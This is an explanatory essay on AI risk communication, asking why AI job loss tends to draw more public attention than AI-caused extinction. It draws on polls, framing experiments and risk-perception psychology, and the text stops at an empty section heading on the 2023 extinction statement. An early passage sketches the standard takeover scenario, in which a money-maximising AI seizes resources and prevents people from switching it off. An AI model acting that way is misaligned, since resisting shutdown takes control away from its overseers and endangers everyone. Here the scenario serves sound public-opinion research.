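# Job loss and extinction in AI risk communication: what draws public attention, and what framing changes

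## The two dangers and how public attention is measured

AI risk communication is the effort to tell the public about dangers from artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, campaigners, politicians and the heads of companies that build AI all take part. Much of what they say concerns two dangers, that AI may put large numbers of people out of work and that it may kill everyone. A common assumption is that job loss draws attention more readily, since most people know what it's like to need a wage. Polls give this assumption some support, but how much depends on what "attention" means and how the pollster worded the question.

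AI systems can already write copy, produce images and program computers. The argument about job loss is that as these systems improve, employers will give them more work, and the people they displace will find new jobs too slowly or find that AI can do those jobs too. The weaker version of this warning covers particular trades, much as hand workers lost their livelihoods to the spinning jenny in the eighteenth century, while the stronger version predicts mass unemployment. Even mass unemployment is a mid-size risk, meaning one that would seriously harm millions of people but that society would survive.

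Extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. The usual argument starts from superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially everything. Developers do not know how to design systems they can fully control, so a superintelligent one might pursue something its makers never wanted. Travis M., in *Study Report*, a survey write-up for the website Clearer Thinking, gave participants the example of a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible. Such a system would have a reason to seize every resource within reach and to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not make money while off. If it were cleverer than the people trying to stop it, they would probably fail. The wider term "existential risk" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. Pollsters often ask about superintelligence,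 loss of control or threats to human survival instead of extinction as such, and a person could easily answer those questions differently from one about extinction.

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, and so which problem, cause and remedy the audience sees. Suppose a company releases an AI system that can do a week of a programmer's work without supervision. One journalist writes about jobs, saying that programmers face redundancy because employers want to save money, and that the government should pay for retraining or better unemployment benefits. Another writes about human survival, saying that a system that can program can help build its own successor, that rival companies are racing to let it, and that governments should limit how capable a system anyone may build. Both journalists may be right, but their readers will worry about different things and, if they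 write to their representatives, will ask for different laws.

### Attention, concern, salience and mobilisation

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and noted that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things. "Drawing attention" is also ambiguous. It can refer to attention itself, concern, salience or mobilisation, and a warning may increase one of these but not another.

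Strictly, public attention is what people look at, search for, share or read about, whatever they conclude from it. The natural way to measure it is to observe behaviour, but few researchers do. Nearly 60% of the studies in the review by Biały and colleagues relied on surveys, while 4.4% used social media data and 3.2% analysed news media. Surveys instead record what people say they have heard or read. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that 95% of US adults had heard or read at least a little about AI. That figure doesn't show which dangers they had heard of, if any.

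Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster names the danger. Newspapers usually report this figure, and it tends to be high. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a Quinnipiac University poll of September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. To measure it, a pollster ideally asks a question that names no issues. In July, Gallup (2026) asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. From January to July 2026, the category for advances in computers and technology never rose above 1%. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate category for AI, so Gallup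 may have counted some answers about AI taking jobs under unemployment instead.

In one pollster's September 2026 survey, almost three quarters of Americans were concerned about AI and human survival. In Gallup's polls in the months up to July, at most about one in a hundred named technology as the country's main problem. The dates differ, but both findings could be true at once, because people can worry about many things and Gallup's question pushes them to name the most pressing one. A less demanding question lets people choose several issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports one such poll, conducted in October 2026 among 1,119 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In it, 35% put AI among the most important issues for their vote, far behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and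 the war with Iran (64%).

Mobilisation is action that people take because of an issue, such as signing a petition, contacting a representative or changing a vote. Polls measure it poorly, because people can agree with a pollster without acting on the issue. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in late September 2026, also reported in EconoTimes, 91% thought guardrails on AI important and 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Compared with the 35% who counted AI among their main voting issues, this support looks more like agreement that would not decide most people's votes. Even naming AI as a voting issue is only a statement, so evidence of mobilisation has to come from counts of signatures, calls and ballots.

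### How the question changes the answer

Differences in wording can greatly change the results of polls about AI. To see how much, Roser compared five recent American surveys in November 2026 for the data publication Our World in Data. He included only surveys that sample people at random, either by dialling random telephone numbers or by using panels recruited at random. He excluded the many polls that anyone can sign up to join, because their results can be misleading. In one example he gave, 20% of Americans under 30 in such a poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to its random panel.

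The clearest contrast among the five is between Pew and Quinnipiac. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited or more excited than concerned, and also offered a middle answer. In response, 52% said they were more concerned, 9% said they were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults by telephone in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. The negative shares are nearly the same, but Quinnipiac's positive share is almost four times Pew's.

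The middle option probably explains part of the 25-point difference between Pew and Quinnipiac, because people mildly in favour of AI may choose it when it is offered and give a positive answer when it isn't. Gallup also offered a middle answer and also found only 9% positive. But Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still be uneasy about it. Because the two surveys differ in both respects, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the middle option alone. All five surveys, despite their different questions, found more Americans negative than positive.

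A "not sure" option works in a similar way. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew offers it because AI is not at the front of most people's minds. When Pew asked adults whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 43% said harm, 24% said benefit and a third were not sure. Without that option, the unsure third would have to choose another answer, and the pollster would report opinions that many of them had formed on the spot.

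People's answers also depend on whose life the question is about. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% of participants gave one of the two highest ratings of concern about AI's effects on society, and 35% did so about its effects on their own lives. Comparing each person's two answers, Travis M. found that 43% of participants were more worried for society than for themselves, and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves. A poll on whether AI threatens "jobs" and a poll on whether it threatens "your job" will therefore get different results without either being wrong.

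Researchers test the effect of a particular wording with a survey experiment, in which they show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should differ only in what they read. Simply comparing people who have read alarming articles about AI with people who haven't would prove little, since those who seek out such articles may already have been alarmed. Survey experiments made up 12.4% of the studies that Biały and colleagues collected.

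Two early tests of question wording found little or no effect. Both appear in *Appendix C*, the statistical annex to a survey of 2,000 Americans that GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published in January 2019. The researchers asked some people whether "AI" needs careful management, others about "AI and robots", and others about "robots". Agreement was nearly the same in all three groups. Another question asked whether the technology would create or destroy jobs. The researchers gave people a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none, and again found no detectable difference.

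The Clearer Thinking study also included an experiment. Of its 403 participants, 200 read a one-sentence definition of each danger, and 203 read the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on earth. Average concern across all the dangers, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.14 points higher in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Travis M. concluded that more vivid detail does not reliably raise concern. This seems fair, but 403 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. Because both groups read about the same dangers, the experiment also did not test the effect of replacing one danger with another, which is the choice that communicators face.

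### Which danger came first before 2026

Few surveys from before 2026 asked the same people about both job loss and extinction. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks, almost absent from the empirical studies they read. In most of the surveys that covered both dangers, job loss came out ahead, by widely varying margins.

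In the 2019 report on the GovAI survey, respondents gave technological unemployment a slightly higher chance of affecting large numbers of Americans than a "critical AI systems failure", averaging 62% against 55%. They rated the two almost equally important, at 2.50 and 2.47. A systems failure is a much vaguer and possibly much milder event than extinction.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, came closer to the comparison. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults and received 1,026 completed surveys between June and October 2024. For each of six developments, respondents had to say whether or not AI would lead to it. 40.9% expected a major rise in unemployment, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 82.6% expected medical breakthroughs. The question measured expectations rather than worries, but the seven-point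 gap between the two dangers is smaller than talk of a remote, science-fiction danger would suggest.

Only 28.4% of the Swedish respondents expected computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, fewer than expected superintelligent machines that nobody can control. This is odd, because one would expect the first kind of machine to arrive before the second. Some respondents were probably expressing a general sense of menace and had no particular sequence of events in mind. Fors Connolly and colleagues statistically grouped respondents with similar answers, and their results fit that guess, since people who expected one danger generally expected the other. In the ambivalent group, about 42% of the sample, the estimated chance of expecting mass unemployment was 70% and of expecting uncontrollable superintelligence 65%. Among the optimists, about 47% of the sample, the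 figures were 21% and 11%.

The gap is widest in the Clearer Thinking study, from October 2025. Its participants rated sixteen concerns one at a time, in random order. Misinformation came top, the elimination of jobs fourth and superintelligence thirteenth. This ranking is tentative. Participants came through an online recruitment platform, the sort of sample that Roser leaves out, and many neighbouring items scored too close together to separate. The short definition of superintelligence called it a "hypothetical scenario" and mentioned possible harm to humanity, but not death. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs", a large part of what people who warn of extinction fear, came seventh. Superintelligence still scored above "somewhat concerned" on average, as did all but one of the sixteen concerns.

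Job loss is also where the public parts company with specialists. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report Pew surveys of 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and of 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. Among the public 56% were extremely or very concerned about job loss, against 25% of the experts, and 64% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, against 39%. On inaccurate information the two groups were almost level, at 66% and 70%. The public, in other words, did not simply worry more about everything. (The experts were people who had written for or presented at AI conferences and chose to reply, so they do not stand for the whole field.)

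All these figures come from questions in which the pollster named the danger. In a later survey, Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high, 57% of adults, to explain why in their own words. Of these, 27% wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships, 18% about inaccurate information, 17% about losing control of AI, and 9% about job loss, according to Yam's interview with 80,000 Hours. That is roughly one in ten of all adults for loss of control and one in twenty for job loss, the reverse of the usual order. A notable number of people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Yam suspects that decades of films had primed them. Loss of control is not the same as extinction, and some of those answers may have been about slow regulation rather than machines killing people. But they are evidence against the idea that people think of job loss first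 when they think about AI.

Up to the end of 2025, job loss ranked first when pollsters named both dangers, but ranked below loss of control when people answered in their own words. Later sections cover whether this pattern has held.

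## Why a nearer and smaller danger may hold attention better

Campaigners who would rather warn about jobs than about extinction often appeal to psychology, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) does at length. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand regulation of AI. The paper argues that warnings of extinction won't create this demand because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Research on memorable examples, distance and large numbers seems to support this argument.

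Most of this research comes from experiments unrelated to AI. Some of the results have replicated well and others badly, and several concern memory or judged probability rather than attention. An old finding about dread also predicts the reverse, and huge crowds once took to the streets over nuclear war, a danger on the scale of extinction.

### Examples that come to mind

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this happens because words beginning with K, for example, are much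 easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. In another experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

Applied to AI, the heuristic seems to favour job loss, because most people know somebody who has been made redundant and nobody has seen human extinction. But Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no real precedent, people imagine a story that leads to it from the present, and think the event likely if a convincing story comes easily. Their example was thermonuclear war, which seems more probable after watching a film in which one starts by accident. A convincing story about AI could likewise make extinction seem more probable, and this may have happened with the Pew respondents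 who mentioned *The Terminator*.

Experience can also make people underestimate a familiar danger. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of flood plains by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Similarly, someone who remembers a factory closing might expect AI to eliminate some of a town's jobs without seriously considering that it could replace most office workers.

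Many Labs 3 repeated the letter experiment with about 2,900 people and found the same error, with an average effect of half a standard deviation, according to *Availability*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. The cause of the error is less clear. Most consonants are more common in first position, and Tversky and Kahneman picked their five from the minority that aren't, so someone who reasonably assumed the pattern held for every consonant would have got all five wrong without recalling any words. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, compared availability with other explanations of this kind, including that people judge vowels and consonants as classes.

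Related experiments study the feeling of ease directly, for instance by having people recall either a few examples of something or many. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that the 200 significant results from these experiments could all be due to journals publishing successes and not failures, and that the only registered replication supports this reading. If so, the letter result would still hold, but much of the evidence for the mechanism behind it would be lost.

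*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested the heuristic on real dangers. A famous 1978 study asked Americans to estimate yearly deaths from 41 causes and concluded that they overestimated dramatic ones, such as tornadoes and murder, because newspapers covered these heavily. In the newspaper sampled, reports of murder were 9.6 times as common as reports of suicide, although murder was rarer. Pachur reanalysed the data together with two later sets from Germany and Switzerland. The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries, but only the original American sample showed the matching error in people's estimates. In all three, the number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates.

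This supports the job-loss argument more than the original theory did. If people discount what they see in the media and trust what happens to those around them, a cousin who loses a job to a chatbot will influence them more than any number of headlines. Extinction offers no such personal example. But this helps the job-loss argument only once people know someone who has lost a job this way, and Pachur's data cover estimates of numbers of deaths, which, as he points out, don't show what people worry about.

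People don't consider extinction very unlikely, as we would expect them to if a lack of examples were the reason it gets less attention. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. The median in an earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk was 6%. The lay estimates are probably fragile, since only 3.1% of people in an earlier study that asked when humanity would die out gave a date within a hundred years. Still, they give little support to the idea that the public ignores extinction because it seems impossible.

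### Whether it could happen to me

The second explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. In *Self-Reference and the Encoding of Personal Information*, Rogers, Kuiper and Kirker (1977) showed 32 students forty adjectives and asked one question about each. The question was whether the word was in big letters, rhymed with another word, meant the same as another word, or described the student. Each question was used for ten adjectives. The students then had three minutes to write down all the adjectives they could remember, a test they had not expected. On average they recalled 2.84 of the ten words they had compared with themselves, 1.33 of those they had judged for meaning, 0.68 for rhyme and 0.34 for letter size.

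The self-reference effect has held up. Symons and Johnson (1997), in *The Self-Reference Effect in Memory*, combined 129 comparisons of self-reference with another task and found an average memory advantage of half a standard deviation for self-reference. The advantage was larger (0.65) when the other task was about a word's meaning and smaller (0.35) when it was about another person. It fell to 0.20 when that person was someone close, such as the participant's mother. Symons and Johnson concluded that self-reference helps because people know a great deal about themselves and are well practiced in using that knowledge, not because the self is a special device in memory. People have nearly as much knowledge of their mothers, and nearly as much practice in using it.

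The prediction for AI is that people will remember a warning about their own job, or their child's, better than one about something they have never come across. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to AI takeover, which they say has no parallel in anyone's life. In the search data they cite, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through 2023 and after. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots, a danger any parent can imagine for their own child.

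I don't think the laboratory effect is enough to support this argument. It concerns remembering adjectives for a few minutes, and people can remember a warning without worrying about it or acting on it. Extinction would also affect the reader personally, since it would affect everyone. And the argument doesn't clearly favour jobs, since Trippenbach and colleagues list job disruption alongside extinction among the stories that may seem "abstract and far removed" from daily life. An accountant with a secure job who has never used a chatbot may find both equally remote. The Clearer Thinking survey also fits the theory poorly, since far more of its participants worried about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves.

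Psychological distance is a broader version of the same idea. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that an event can be distant in time, in space, in the kind of people it happens to, and in how hypothetical it is. The more distant the event, the more abstractly people think about it. In early experiments, students described activities that they would do either tomorrow or next year. They tended to describe the purpose of next year's activities and the practical steps of tomorrow's. For example, a student might describe reading a science fiction book as broadening her horizons if she would do it next year, but as turning pages if she would do it tomorrow.

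Extinction by AI is very hypothetical and, at least for people who don't expect it soon, distant in time. Job loss is less hypothetical and less distant. But the theory is about how concretely people think, and it is a further assumption that they care less about what they think of abstractly. Climate campaigners have acted on this assumption by describing floods and heatwaves in the reader's own region, and Brügger and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, found mixed evidence for this approach. Communicators can also reduce distance in time by forecasting the danger sooner, which a later experiment on job loss tested.

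### Why eight billion deaths don't feel much worse

A well-known experiment about saving birds suggests that people's concern hardly rises with the size of the harm. If it rose in proportion, extinction would crowd out every other concern. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The groups read that the measure would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

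The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their feelings about that image determine how much they would pay. Critics have replied that the survey also gave the bird deaths as a share of the population, under 1% in the first two versions and about 2% in the third, so the three losses may have looked similarly small. Other surveys have found more sensitivity to numbers.

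The psychologist Paul Slovic made a similar argument about people in *"If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act"* (2007). He thinks each additional death adds less feeling than the one before, until the numbers mean nothing to people. He calls this psychic numbing. In an experiment he ran with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to charity. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after reading both.

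Numbing would explain why extinction doesn't get eight thousand times the concern of a disaster that kills a million people, but not why it would get less concern than unemployment, which kills hardly anyone directly. To explain that, job loss would have to draw extra concern because it is easy to picture happening to one person, as Rokia's hunger was. A journalist can easily write about a laid-off translator with a mortgage, but could also write about one family in the last week of human history, as novelists have. Job loss's advantage may therefore come from how campaigners have presented extinction so far.

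Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how people judge extinction, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It has three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst, but which of the two differences is bigger depends on what matters more. If it is the number of deaths, the first difference is bigger, because it is 80% of humanity and the second is only the remaining 20%. If it is humanity's future, the second is bigger, because survivors of the 80% catastrophe could rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

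Parfit thought the second step was much bigger and expected most people to disagree with him, and most participants did. Among 213 British participants who had put the outcomes in the expected order, 23% chose the second step, as did 19% of 144 Americans. Schubert and colleagues gave other groups altered versions to find out why. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth added that this future would be better than today in every way.

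| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| No more children | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Very good long-term future | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the original version are statistically significant except the American result for "no more children", which narrowly misses significance. The pattern suggests that people are thinking about the victims, since more of them see extinction as a separate kind of loss when no humans die or when the future is mentioned. People still care about extinction. In a first study of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and the average answer on whether it needs to be prevented was 6 out of 7.

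Communicators who warn of extinction with Parfit's argument in mind are relying on a thought that about four in five listeners don't have unless prompted. Without it, listeners probably hear "AI could kill everyone" as a warning of a very big disaster and give no extra weight to the fact that no one would be left. A single sentence about the future changed many participants' answers, so the thought isn't hard to convey. But participants were already comparing two catastrophes on a page, so the result doesn't show whether the sentence would make anyone pay attention to extinction.

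### Extinction as one priority among several

Coleman and colleagues come closer to that question, because they had people rank extinction against ordinary problems. When one sample of Americans was asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In another sample, 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues. On average it came sixth, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. Unemployment was not on the list, and the closest issue to job loss was poverty, which came second.

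They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30%, six times the group's median estimate of the actual risk. Risk managers favor a very different rule, which Price (2024) states in *Big bang, low bar*: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, 30% is a very high threshold for extinction, the worst failure of all.

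Two experiments tested ways to lower people's threshold for extinction, meaning how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. In the first, half of the 1,000 participants began by answering the same question about the death of a whole city of one million. Their median threshold for extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other half. In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the size of its consequences, the core of expected value theory. The training did not change the threshold. Neither experiment led participants to give extinction more priority over health care, education and other issues.

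Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, but I'm a little cautious about that conclusion because the untreated groups in their two experiments differed so much. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. That difference is larger than the effect of either treatment, even though the samples came from the same recruitment website two months apart. The wording or order of the questions may well have moved people. The experiments do show that a lower threshold, or a lesson in arithmetic, isn't enough. People whom a campaigner persuades that AI has a 10% chance of killing them may therefore still vote on health care.

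### Growth and death

Exponential growth bias, another of the three barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues put first, is the tendency to underestimate anything that multiplies at a steady rate. Tversky and Kahneman reported a related error in a 1973 paper. They gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The right answer is 40,320. People seem to work out the first few steps and then guess the rest, and they guess very low when the first numbers are small. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found the same kind of error when they asked people to continue a series that nearly tripled at each step.

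The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is robust and can affect politics. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and that correcting the mistake made them more willing to support restrictions. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people who can't picture exponential growth will find it unrealistic that AI could improve itself into superintelligence within a few years.

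That may be right, but the argument applies to jobs as well as extinction. If AI is improving exponentially, people should also underestimate how many jobs it will take. It isn't clear that they do, since Pew found the American public considerably more pessimistic about jobs than AI experts were. The bias might explain why people expect all of AI's effects to come later than they will, but it doesn't explain why they would worry about one effect more than the other, unless extinction depends more heavily on runaway growth, as it does in only some scenarios.

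The remaining barrier is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s, people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by holding on to their culture's beliefs and their self-esteem. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those beliefs more strongly. In an early experiment, 22 municipal court judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had first answered questions about their own death set it at $455 on average, and the others at $50. In a later experiment, American students who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of a critical one.

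In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated the later experiment at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories followed advice from the original researchers and others worked out the procedure themselves, but neither group reproduced the effect. Supporters of the theory replied that several laboratories had recruited too few people and that a stricter analysis would have found an effect. One failure doesn't refute the theory, which is based on hundreds of other experiments, but many of those were small and date from a period when psychologists rarely published null results.

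Even if the theory is correct, it may not be about attention. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the boldness of the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches the public's attention, but claim that most people then dismiss it. So the theory would predict that people notice the warning and reject it. Research on fear appeals, covered below with the book that shares the slogan's name, is a more direct guide to whether they reject it. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that campaigners misjudge the public because members of the AI safety community are unusual in having responded to warnings of death by taking action. But that response could as easily be a sign that the barrier is weaker than the authors think.

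### Dread, and the example of nuclear war

One of the most cited findings about risk suggests that extinction should hold attention better than job loss, contrary to all the explanations so far. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic summarised a decade of studies in which people had rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how controllable, familiar and deadly they were. The ratings fell into two main groups. The first, which he called dread, is high for hazards that are catastrophic, fatal and outside people's control. The second measures how unknown a hazard is, and is high for those that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it and the more they wanted the government to regulate it.

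College students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Neither the students nor the League members had much personal experience of nuclear accidents. An AI system that escapes control and kills everyone would score close to the maximum on nearly every quality that Slovic listed. Losing a job is frightening but familiar, and people usually recover from it.

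Other researchers have found the same two groups of qualities in many countries. The main criticism, which Lennart Sjöberg made in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), is that the studies averaged everyone's ratings before looking for patterns. Averaging makes dread seem a better predictor than it is, and dread explains much less of the difference between individuals. Dread also describes how people rate a hazard that a researcher has named, so it should predict responses best in polls that name the danger. But before 2026, extinction usually ranked below job loss when pollsters named both, and loss of control did better when Pew let people answer in their own words.

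Nuclear war is a rougher but more realistic test, because by the early 1980s many people believed it could end humanity. On 12 June 1982 a crowd of a million, by some counts, filled Central Park and the streets of New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Voters approved the freeze in all but one of the states that held referendums on it that year. On 20 November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about the destruction of Kansas City and the slow deaths of survivors in nearby Lawrence. About 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

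Trippenbach and colleagues count the film as a success in raising the salience of an issue. Surveys before and after the broadcast found that it got people thinking and talking about nuclear war, but that few changed their opinions on arms policy. The film also came seventeen months after the New York march, so it can't have created the movement, which more likely created an audience for it.

The mechanisms vary in how well they explain the public mobilisation against nuclear war. If people avoid thoughts of death, they should have stayed at home, but they didn't. Numbing by large numbers should have applied to nuclear war as much as to AI. Dread easily predicts the mobilisation, and so does availability in Tversky and Kahneman's fuller version, where a vivid story can stand in for a remembered event. Distance also fits reasonably well, because missiles could have arrived within half an hour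 on any day.

Self-reference is the disputed case, since no one had lived through a full nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues answer this objection in a footnote, saying that schoolchildren everywhere had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that in 1983 millions of people could still remember bombed cities in Europe and Asia. This is a fair point about Europe but a weaker one about the United States, where one of the largest marches took place even though mainland cities had never been bombed. But if they are right that people could grasp the end of the world from having seen two cities destroyed, then the scale of extinction was never the obstacle, and AI in 2025 lacked a smaller disaster of the same kind, as Hiroshima was for nuclear war.

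### News, organisations and competing worries

The nuclear freeze campaign had a demand that fitted into one sentence, and churches, doctors' associations and town councils took it up. No theory of individual psychology includes such causes, but similar ones may explain much of why job loss draws more public attention than extinction.

News coverage is one reason a nearer and smaller danger may hold attention better. In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that journalists favour events that fit their publication schedule, so a murder makes a better story than the slow building of a dam. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics gives reporters new employment figures every month, usually on a Friday, and companies announce layoffs in between. Each time, a reporter can ask whether AI played a part, even if it didn't. There are no monthly figures for extinction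 risk, which gets into the news when someone publishes an open letter or a book, or resigns over it. How far the public trusts that person then matters a great deal.

Regular coverage can affect how important an issue seems even if it doesn't distort people's estimates of risk. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential election. The voters' ranking of the issues almost perfectly matched the amount of coverage each had received. A correlation in one town can't show whether coverage shaped voters' priorities or reflected them, but later experiments that varied what people saw on the news found that more coverage made issues seem more important.

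Some organisations also have a stake in preventing job loss. Redundancies threaten a trade union's members, dues and paid officials. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days and won limits on studios' use of AI in its new contract. Few campaigns about extinction can point to anything comparable. Schubert and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work, that protection against catastrophe is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A screenwriter who doesn't strike also benefits from the contract, but unions have spent more than a century finding ways round that problem.

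Political parties, too, have long had positions on unemployment, so a politician who worries about AI and jobs can propose familiar policies such as retraining, longer benefits or a tax. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries. AI ranked low on the list of problems, below war, climate change and unemployment, but people on lower incomes were more worried about it. They suggest that these people see AI as one more part of an economic system that already works against them. This is a plausible interpretation of a correlation. If it is right, job loss gets attention partly because people connect it to an older complaint.

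The obvious remedies for extinction risk are international limits on how capable an AI system anyone may build, and no agency exists to enforce them. Still, Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans in one sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when another sample rated who could make a meaningful difference, governments scored 5.8 out of 7 and ordinary citizens 3.0, the lowest of six groups. Someone who believes citizens have little influence may be quite worried and still see no reason to go to a meeting, so this belief explains low mobilisation better than it explains low concern.

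If attention is limited, the two dangers may also compete for it. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber used the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can only worry so much, so when one fear grows, others shrink. If she is right, people would worry less about extinction during a recession and less about jobs during a scare about extinction. The charge that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms depends on a similar idea.

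The pandemic created a major new worry within weeks, which let researchers test whether it would displace existing ones. Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK Climate Change Perceptions*, surveyed the same British people in 2019 and June 2020 and found that their concern about climate change had not fallen. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, measured worry and attention separately. Attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but people who became more worried about one tended to become more worried about the other.

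This evidence suggests that the limit is on people's attention rather than their fear. A month of bad employment figures could push extinction off the front page, but people would be no less afraid of it when the next open letter or resignation came along.

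## The 2023 statement on extinction and the charge that it distracts from present harms

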